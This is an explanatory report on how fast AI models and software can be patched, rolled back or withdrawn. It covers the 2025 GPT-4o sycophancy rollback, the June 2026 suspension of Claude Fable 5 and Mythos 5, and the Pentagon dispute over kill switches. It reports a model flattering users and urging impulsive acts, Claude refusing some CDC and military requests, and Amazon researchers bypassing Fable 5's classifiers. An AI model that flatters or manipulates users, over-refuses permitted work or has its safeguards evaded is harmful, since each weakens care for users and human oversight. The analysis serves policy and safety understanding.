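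The 9-day median did not change between 2024 and 2025, but the number of cases grew by 78%, so more were still open at each point. In all four years of data, around 60% of cases were still open a week after detection. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that Verizon's analysts wondered whether this was a "speed of light" for patching that depends on human approval. Abbasi leads Qualys's research unit, and Qualys sells the automation he recommends, so the interpretation deserves more caution than the counts. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the data predate the surge in flaws found with AI, which may have increased the backlog since.

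### Counting the exposure

A simple model puts a number on the difference between patching and withdrawal. Suppose that there are *N* vulnerable copies of a program and that nobody ever patches a fraction *f* of them. Among the others, the number still unpatched halves every *h* days. Then after *t* days:

*copies still vulnerable = N × [f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)]*

Suppose a million installed copies of a program are vulnerable and 10% of them will never be patched. If the number of vulnerable copies among the other 900,000 halves every 30 days, an eighth of them, or 112,500, are still vulnerable after 90 days. Adding the 100,000 that will never be patched gives 212,500.

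An attacker can use a copy on any day that it stays vulnerable, so it makes sense to add up the days as well. One copy that is vulnerable for one day counts as one copy-day. Over the first *T* days the total is:

*exposure = N × [f × T + (1 − f) × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))]*

This gives about 43.1 million copy-days over the first 90 days, including 9 million from copies that nobody will patch. Over a year, the total reaches about 75 million, and those copies account for almost half.

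Suppose a million people use a hosted model and the provider withdraws it in 3.5 hours. Even if all of them have access until the end, the exposure is 1,000,000 × 3.5/24, or about 0.15 million user-days. The patch leaves roughly 300 times as much exposure.

The half-life of 30 days was an assumption, and measured values can replace it. The 45 days that Nappa and colleagues found cannot be used directly in the formula, because it is the time to patch half of all vulnerable machines, including those that nobody will ever patch. If 10% are again never patched, the number of unpatched machines among the rest must halve every 38.5 days for half of all the machines to be patched by day 45. Qualys's curve needs no half-life, because one can join its measured points with straight lines and calculate the area underneath. Qualys recommends a similar measure, which it calls Risk Mass.

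| Case, for a million copies or users | Still vulnerable after about 90 days | Exposure over that time, in copy-days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed half-life of 30 days | 212,500 | 43.1 million |
| Personal computers, from Nappa and colleagues | 278,000 | 49 million |
| Organisations in 2025, from Qualys | 206,000 | about 34 million |
| Hosted model, withdrawn in 3.5 hours | 0 | 0.15 million |

The formula underestimates how many cases in Qualys's data stay open for a long time. With *f* set to 9% and a half-life of 15.5 days, chosen to match the data on day 28, it predicts that 10.6% of cases will be open on day 91. The actual figure was 20.6%. People patch the easy machines first, so the patching rate slows over time, which a single half-life doesn't account for.

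The comparison measures time from when the patch or the order to withdraw is ready. Counting from discovery would add 17 million copy-days to the patch's total for a million copies, because 17 days passed between Mehta's discovery and OpenSSL's release. A withdrawal can also be delayed by days while the provider detects the problem and decides to act.

### What copy-days leave out

A patch removes the flaw and keeps the function, while withdrawal removes both, but the calculation counts them as equally good results. An operator who patched OpenSSL still had an encrypted website. When a model is withdrawn because it is too good at breaking into computers, people who used it for translation can no longer do so, and the figure of 0.15 million copy-days does not include that loss.

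Counting unpatched servers treats every copy as equally dangerous. The 500 most popular websites had all patched Heartbleed within two days, so exposure weighted by visitors would have fallen much faster than the number of vulnerable servers. Users of a hosted model also pose unequal risks, because most would never have tried to misuse it.

Owners of flawed software generally want the patch, because the flaw puts their own machines at risk. But when the flaw is that a model will help with an attack, someone who wants that help has no reason to install the patch. For an installed model, the unpatched fraction *f* could therefore be close to 100% among would-be attackers, however quickly everyone else updated. The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it without users' consent.

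Neither patching nor withdrawal can undo what has already happened. Heartbleed could have given attackers a site's private key, the secret number that proves the site's identity. A thief could keep using the key after the patch, so operators also had to replace the key and its certificate. Durumeric and colleagues found that 73% of the hosts vulnerable on 9 April had patched a month later, but only 10% of the vulnerable popular sites had replaced their certificates. Of those, 14% had kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them if the key had been stolen. Similarly, if a hosted model has already written working attack code for someone, that person still has the code after the model is withdrawn.

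### Repairing a hosted model

A provider can often repair a hosted model instead of withdrawing it, and the repair reaches every user without any action from them. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service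 stable.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The sycophantic version was in full service for about three days before OpenAI began the rollback. That is a long time for a kill switch, but OpenAI took most of it to notice the problem. By comparison, Qualys found that organisations had still not patched two-thirds of their machines after a week.

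A rollback, however, undoes all of an update's changes, including the useful ones. When OpenAI removed the flattery, users also lost changes meant to improve the model's memory and give it fresher data. To keep those changes without the flattery, OpenAI had to go back to training.

Correcting a model's behaviour is harder than patching a line of code. OpenSSL's developers could find exactly where the program failed to check a length, and their repair discarded any message whose stated length was greater than its real one. Anyone could test the result with a single request. GPT-4o's behaviour came from its whole set of weights, so there was no faulty line to find. Training had adjusted those weights to score highly on several reward signals at once. OpenAI believes that each of its changes looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.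 One of the new signals was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's checks had missed the problem for similar reasons. The model did well in the standard pre-release tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users seemed to like the new version in a trial, but this was weak evidence because people often like being flattered. Although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, the company gave more weight to the trial and launched the model anyway.

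Sycophancy is also harder to define than an overlong message, because kindness to a grieving person and flattery of a bad business plan may differ only in degree. If engineers train a model not to flatter, they may also make it less kind or change its answers on an unrelated subject, and they cannot test every conversation to find out. They can avoid retraining the model by adding a filter outside it, but the filter makes its own errors, as Anthropic found when the new classifier for Fable 5 flagged a larger number of harmless requests.

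### Automatic updates

Automatic updates fall between patching and central control. The vendor decides when to send the update, and the software on each machine downloads and installs it without asking the owner. But the machine has to be on and connected, and often somebody has to restart the program.

Google's Chrome browser updated itself automatically throughout the period that Nappa and colleagues studied, and it was patched fastest of the ten programs. Half of the vulnerable machines had the patch within 15 days, compared with 79 for Microsoft Word and 247 for Flash, but Chrome still took 246 days to reach 90%. An earlier study had found that 97% of Chrome browsers in use had a new version within three weeks. Nappa and colleagues attribute the difference to copies that people had installed but rarely opened. They also showed that attackers can exploit such copies, demonstrating two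 attacks that made a machine run an old, forgotten version of a program even though its owner had a newer one.

An automatic update can also damage machines faster than the vendor can repair them. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent files describing new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and Windows machines that received it crashed. The file supplied 21 values to a program that expected 20, and the program read past the end of its data. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through.

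CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Machines that first connected after that time were safe. But TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million Windows devices had already been hit, including computers at hospitals and airlines. Many crashed again each time they restarted. The company's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered manual steps for machines that could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file.

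So people had to repair many of the machines one by one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that some were working again within hours, and that the company introduced automated methods on 22 July. Compared with the week before the incident, more than 97% of its Windows sensors (the copies of Falcon on customers' machines) were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include machines that had never crashed. Even by this measure, getting back to normal took about ten days, although CrowdStrike had fixed the file in 78 minutes.

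Customers could not delay the faulty file. They could run the main Falcon program one or two versions behind, so that others would meet any problems first, but that option did not cover the attack-description files. CrowdStrike had treated those files as data that needed to arrive quickly and sent them to everyone at once. After the incident, it began releasing them in stages and let customers decide when to install them. A bad file should now reach fewer machines, but customers who delay these files will also get protection against new attacks later.

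## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By June 2026 Anthropic sold its models through its own apps and API, the largest cloud companies, and smaller firms that passed requests along. When the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could change the settings on its own servers, but some customers were using copies on servers it did not run. The suspension is therefore a good test of how quickly a provider can withdraw a model that other companies also sell.

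### Three days on sale

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Gerstenhaber's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that Fable 5 was generally available on Google Cloud. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

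That week, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's classifiers, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of this when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

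On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Fortune (2026) also reported a 90-minute deadline, based on a source familiar with Anthropic. If the call came at 1 pm, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before any formal order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the order's arrival, but it relies on other outlets' reports, and Herrera and Nolan, like Axios, put the deadline earlier.

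The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern (21:21 UTC). It took effect immediately and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic now needed government approval to offer either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

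### What the notices say about timing

During the night, companies began posting notices to customers, and monitoring websites saved timestamped copies. IsDown, one of these websites, recorded Anthropic's notice at 00:50 UTC. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) contains the notice from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and its *AI Gateway* (2026) contains one from Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway gives customers access to models from several developers.

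| Company | Notice posted, 13 June (UTC) | Time after the order | Content of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 00:50 | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic has suspended access to both models |
| AWS | 01:26 | 4 h 5 min | Anthropic has asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| Netlify | 08:25 | 11 h 4 min | Requests for Fable 5 are failing because Anthropic has suspended it |

Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, posted *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* and told customers it did not know if or when the model would return. Google Cloud and Microsoft must have cut off Fable 5 too, because Anthropic later promised to re-enable it on both.

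These are the times when the notices were published, and access may have ended earlier or later. Anthropic wrote that it had already suspended the models, so its own cut-off probably came before 00:50. AWS wrote only that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, so it may not have finished doing so. Netlify reported that requests had already begun to fail, perhaps many hours before, so its 11 hours may mostly reflect how long it took to write a notice.

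According to news reports by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan, Fable 5 was offline by about 10 pm Eastern, 4 hours and 39 minutes after the order. Most users had probably lost access by then.

A new setting can reach hundreds of thousands of servers in seconds, so sending out the change can account for very little of that time. The rest probably went on decisions and discussions. Anthropic's staff had to read the letter, work out whom it covered, decide what to do about Americans, and contact the other companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still arguing the case with officials after they told him the controls were coming. If Anthropic had prepared for such an order, it could perhaps have complied in well under an hour.

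AWS filed its notice under one region, Northern Virginia, although the text applied to all regions. A customer in Frankfurt who read only the region label might have expected Fable 5 to keep working there.

Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8 about an hour after suspending the two models. Customers moving over from Fable 5 may have overloaded it. The timing could also be a coincidence, because Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* counts 266 incidents at Anthropic between April and the end of October, more than one a day.

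### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic also cut off people whom the order did not bar from using Fable 5, such as an American in Chicago. It explained afterwards that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order allowed no time to build one.

Under the US government's "deemed export" standard, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even when the person is inside the United States. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government treats access to an AI model in the same way. Under that approach, a German nurse in Ohio who asked Fable 5 to tidy up a letter would have been receiving an export.

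Anthropic could have blocked most users abroad by their IP addresses, but not foreign nationals inside the United States. The information it routinely held about customers would not have identified them, because a Canadian can hold an American bank card and an ordinary driving licence does not prove citizenship. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their citizenship by ticking a box, but some would have lied, and Anthropic would have risked the penalties.

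Checking passports would have been more reliable but slow, and even a good check would produce some errors. If a million people in the United States use a model and 50,000 of them are foreign nationals, a document check that is 99% accurate would admit 500 foreign nationals, each a possible violation, and turn away 9,500 Americans.

Business customers posed a harder problem because everyone who uses a company's software reaches Anthropic through that company's API key, and the user may be someone neither company has identified. Anthropic would have had to make thousands of businesses check their own staff and customers before it could safely leave the model on for any of them.

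A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly did. Anthropic could carry out this narrower request by closing the company's account, because its records were organised by customer. The June order covered a category of people, and those records did not show who belonged to it.

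Anthropic did have some information about its own staff, because American employers must check that their workers are legally allowed to work. Even so, Axios reports that the order immediately affected the company, where many foreign-born employees need the models for their work.

### Copies on other companies' servers

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that offers models from several developers. When a customer sends Claude a request through Bedrock, AWS's servers answer it. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Bedrock has a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and runs. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into these accounts, which the developer cannot access.

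AWS presents this as a protection for customers, since Anthropic cannot read the prompts they send through Bedrock or the answers they get. It also means that Anthropic cannot log in and switch the model off, so on 12 June it had to ask AWS to do so.

AWS agreed, and it had little reason to refuse, since its parent company had reported the problem and was unlikely to want to be seen selling the model. But AWS had a working copy, so Anthropic had no technical means of forcing it to stop and could rely only on whatever its contract and the law provided. A host that was slow or thought the order was wrong could have kept Fable 5 running for its own customers long after Anthropic had turned it off.

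Other routes to Claude differ in who operates the service, even within one cloud company. AWS also sells the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Google Cloud offers a Google-managed version and an Anthropic-managed one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google runs the former and decides when to retire each model there. Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, has two hosting options. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates both, one on its own infrastructure and the other on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Azure option covers only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so Foundry customers who choose Fable 5 or Mythos 5 are using Anthropic's infrastructure.

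| Where the customer buys access | Who runs the model | How Anthropic ends access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | Anthropic | Changes its own settings |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Changes its own settings |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Asks AWS |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Changes its own settings |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Asks Google |
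| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure or Azure | Changes its own settings |
| A gateway that forwards requests | Whichever company receives them | Depends on that company |

The table gives the arrangements as of late 2026, and some may be newer than the suspension. An earlier version of *Claude on Vertex AI*, Anthropic's guide for Google's cloud, already described Google as the operator that set retirement dates. Anthropic therefore probably had to ask Google to suspend the models in June, as it asked AWS. It could probably suspend them on Microsoft's cloud without Microsoft's help, because the route through Anthropic's own infrastructure is the older of the two there, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026).

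Customers thus cannot reliably tell from their bill which company can switch off the model. Two businesses may both pay AWS for Fable 5, one through Bedrock and the other through the Claude Platform, but only the second loses access as soon as Anthropic changes a setting. Anthropic's status page followed the same division in November 2026, listing the Claude Platform on AWS, Foundry and the Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud, but not Bedrock or the Google-managed service. Customers of those two have to check their cloud company's notices instead.

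Gateways such as Netlify's and Vercel's add another company to the chain but do not necessarily delay a withdrawal. If a gateway only forwards requests to Anthropic, they start to fail when Anthropic stops answering, even if the gateway's operator does nothing. If it forwards them to Bedrock, they keep working until AWS withdraws the model.

For a model with several hosts, the withdrawal is complete only when the slowest host has finished:

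*time to withdraw everywhere = the longest, over all hosts, of (contact + decision + propagation + draining)*

Contact is the time it takes the developer to reach someone at the host who can act. If a developer uses five hosts and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing within an hour, all five will do so only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With ten hosts, the figure falls to 35%. The developer can improve these odds by agreeing on emergency contacts and rehearsing with each host, but adding a host never makes the withdrawal faster.

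### Whether the threat justified the order

The government was worried about the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who got past the classifiers might therefore gain abilities that Anthropic had meant to keep for vetted organisations. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set.

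Officials also had doubts about Anthropic before Amazon's report arrived. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, among them a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

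Anthropic responded that the report showed very little. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. The company gave the same task to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. The order did not apply to any of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

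Anthropic seems to have the better case about the report. If much weaker models can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone does little to stop an attacker. But this doesn't fully answer the government's worry, because a trick that gets past the classifiers on an easy task might also get past them on a hard one, where Fable 5 could do things that weaker models cannot. Anthropic says that this trick reached only tasks it blocks as a precaution, and that nobody had found a way to unlock the dangerous abilities broadly. It also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order. Most of this evidence, though, comes from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling the model.

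The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved before the order. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic at first dismissed the problem and would do nothing about it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic appears to have refused to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, and the administration's side says a pause would have prevented the order.

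Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 on its own servers within minutes on Friday morning, studied the report, and switched the model back on when it chose. Once the order arrived, it needed the government's permission to restore the model. A voluntary pause would still have cut off hundreds of millions of people, and other officials might have expected the same response to the next minor finding. It might also have been hard to end while the government still objected. Even so, Anthropic would have kept more control over when Fable 5 returned.

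### Nineteen days to switch back on

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. That week the head of Anthropic's international business told reporters in Seoul that the company was very confident the models would be back within days, but the controls lasted until the end of the month.

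Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report and evidence with the government and other partners, including Amazon, and also trained the new classifier. The models then came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, which numbered more than 100 according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The version with fewer safeguards returned first. This order makes sense given the nationality problem, because the government could approve a list of named organisations but had no such list for the public.

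The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own apps and API, and promised to restore it on cloud platforms as quickly as possible. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry customers got it soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The extra work of dealing with a separate host might explain some of the wait on AWS's Bedrock service, but it cannot explain the wait on Foundry, where Anthropic runs the service itself.

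Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and for about 18 of them Anthropic did not have permission to offer it to the public. Once it had permission, Anthropic restored the model in about a day because it had kept the weights and could reload them. Anthropic and its hosts had shut the model down by obeying an order, but to restore it, Anthropic had to satisfy officials who had not said exactly what they required, and to build and test a new safeguard during the negotiations.

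The officials finally accepted less than they had reportedly demanded. The new classifier targets a single technique, and Anthropic still says that making any model immune to such techniques is probably impossible. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models.

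Status pages could give very different durations for the suspension. Netlify marked its notice as resolved at 09:44 UTC on 15 June, just over two days after posting it, although Fable 5 stayed off for another 16 days. Companies design status pages for faults that engineers can fix, and Netlify may have closed the notice because it had nothing left to do. Anthropic kept its own notice open for the full 19 days, and Pingoru lists the incident as the company's longest of the year.

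Lutnick's letter also reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

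## Copies that the developer cannot switch off

In June 2026, the copies of Fable 5 available to the public ran on servers belonging to Anthropic or to companies it could contact. If a customer holds a model's weights and owns the hardware, the developer has to ask the customer to switch the model off. The developer can stop providing support and updates and refuse to supply more copies, but the running model can answer questions without any of these. Weights don't wear out either, so a copy that translates contracts in March will translate them just as well in December.

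### Where the copy runs

An air-gapped network has no connection to the developer, and usually none to the internet. New software comes in on a disk or through a one-way link, after someone inside has checked it. The developer cannot send a command to stop the model or see how people are using it. If a developer learns that its model recommends dangerously high doses of a common drug, it can cut off its hosted users immediately, but a military hospital with an air-gapped copy will keep getting the wrong doses until someone there acts on a phone call. The repair is also delayed, because the corrected model has to be brought in and checked in the same way.

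A developer may have remote access to a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the company usually has an internet connection. A bank, for example, might let the developer install updates or log in to diagnose faults. The developer could use that access to shut the model down, but the bank can block it at any time with one firewall rule. Some developers keep more control by supplying the model under a licence that expires unless they renew it.

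Whether a developer can remove a model from a phone or laptop depends largely on the software that manages it. Google's Chrome browser can download and manage a small model, Gemini Nano, on the user's computer. Google could probably remove it from most machines, much as Amazon removed books from Kindles, though a computer that stayed offline would keep it. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over a copy that someone downloads and runs in a separate program, and may not even know that the copy exists.

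| Where the model runs | What the developer can still stop | What it takes to stop a running copy |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Support, new versions and further copies | Someone inside switches it off |
| Customer's own connected servers | The same, plus any online service the model relies on | The customer agrees, or has left a remote route open |
| Phone or computer, inside a product that updates itself | New versions, and often the installed file | The device connects and accepts a change |
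| Any machine, from downloaded open weights | The official download and later versions | Every holder deletes its copy |

The person using a model may not hold the copy. A government office might use a model on a secure platform that a contractor runs, and the contractor could switch the model off even if the developer couldn't. AWS is in a similar position with the models in its Bedrock accounts.

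### The Pentagon's fear of a kill switch

Copies of Claude on classified military networks were at the centre of a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The department has used models called Claude Gov since March 2025, through platforms that Anthropic's partners provide. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model might pick a target and fire without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department asked to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, and on 26 February 2026 it rejected a final demand from the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth.

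On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred it from supplying the department directly or through contractors. The technical argument came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also feared hidden backdoors and "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

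Michael's suspicion had grown when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record link this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

Michael's fear would have been reasonable for a hosted model. Three months later, Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in a few hours, though on government orders.

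Anthropic told the court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude Gov was running on the department's classified systems, the company had no access to the model, could not see how anyone used it, and had no technical means to disable or change it. Anthropic said it could influence the model only before deployment.

Evidence in the California case shows why Anthropic could not switch off the department's copies of its models. Anthropic's role in deployment ended when it handed each model to the department or a contractor. Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software, so to change a deployed model, Anthropic would have to train a new one and the department would have to install it in place of the old one. Cloud companies and the department tested every new model before approving it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores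 and the monitor could not block anything.

Even the ban on the two uses was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct way to detect a breach. Michael said that Anthropic had also wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that its leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic denied seeking such a role. On either account, a commander who went ahead with a banned use without calling would have broken the contract, but Anthropic could not have stopped Claude from running.

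The government offered no evidence against this description. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by August it had backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings people cannot readily inspect. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

The department and its contractors controlled the off switch for Claude Gov. After the ban they had to remove Claude from their own systems, and Hegseth's department gave them six months to do it. Customers can always stop using a model, whether or not the developer hosts it, and some civilian agencies did so much faster. The Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked Claude with immediate effect, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks.

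### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, threw out the designation under that law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Anthropic's lack of remote access mattered a good deal to this ruling, because the memo had described the company as able to access a running system.

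The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" its function. Challenges to it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the government on 25 September.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the argument about the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

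The D.C. Circuit majority did not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" in its plain dictionary sense, to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as declining to allow. On that reading, a company can be a supply chain risk by openly limiting what its product does. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, calls the precedent troubling.

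The lack of a kill switch made little difference to the majority. At the hearing in May, Katsas had already asked Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He said the department would still have an unpredictable model, and within three months it would need another that might be totally different. Bot Mutiny quotes a similar argument from the ruling, that Anthropic shapes Claude through the training of each new version and the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

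Judge Karen Henderson dissented, mainly over the meaning of the law rather than the technology. She read the act as aimed at subversion by deception, and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also accepted that Hegseth could break with the company completely without first working out which uses of Claude were safe to keep.

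Neither ruling has ended the dispute. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but they did not bind it under the broader one. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

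### Influence without a switch

The D.C. Circuit was right that a developer can affect a copy it cannot reach. A refusal learned in training is part of the weights, so it works as well without an internet connection as with one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude would not answer some of the agency's prompts, and nobody at Anthropic had to intervene to cause those refusals.

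But the incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more safeguards. Anthropic also worked with its partners to fix the problem once it knew. Claude Gov has different guardrails so that it will handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse. The department could also test each version before accepting it, and Lin noted that the government never explained in its record why such tests would not be enough. Tests would not catch everything, since testers can only try a sample of prompts and a refusal may appear in a situation they didn't foresee. But every other company's models have the same problem, so it is a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic.

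Contract terms differ from a switch because they work on the people who use the model, who may obey because they fear a lawsuit or want to keep the supplier's goodwill. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, has a point even if the supplier has no switch, because an officer planning an operation may avoid a tool if using it could lead to a legal dispute.

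The supplier's strongest hold is probably over future versions. Just as an air force can own its jets and still need the maker's spare parts, a department with its own copy of Claude would still need new models from Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped supplying them, the old model would keep working but fall behind those of other countries. The department would, however, have months to find another supplier, rather than the hours that users of Fable 5 had.

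Trained refusals, contracts and updates all work slowly, and the developer has to arrange the first two in advance. It must train refusals into the model before delivery, and a contract covers only the uses somebody thought to mention. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after delivery, it can offer a safer version, but only the customer can install it. The customer may have good reasons to agree, as owners of flawed software usually do. When Anthropic gave up the ability to switch off Claude Gov, it lost the ability to respond to surprises in the model, even though it still shaped how the model behaved.

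### Withdrawing a model that people have downloaded

A developer that says it has withdrawn an open-weight model may have closed a demonstration, deleted the official download or tried to remove other people's copies, and these actions have very different effects.

In November 2022, Meta put Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, on a public website. Users quickly got it to write nonsense that sounded authoritative, and Meta took the demo down after three days. It left the weights available to researchers, so the people who lost access were mainly those who could not run the model themselves.

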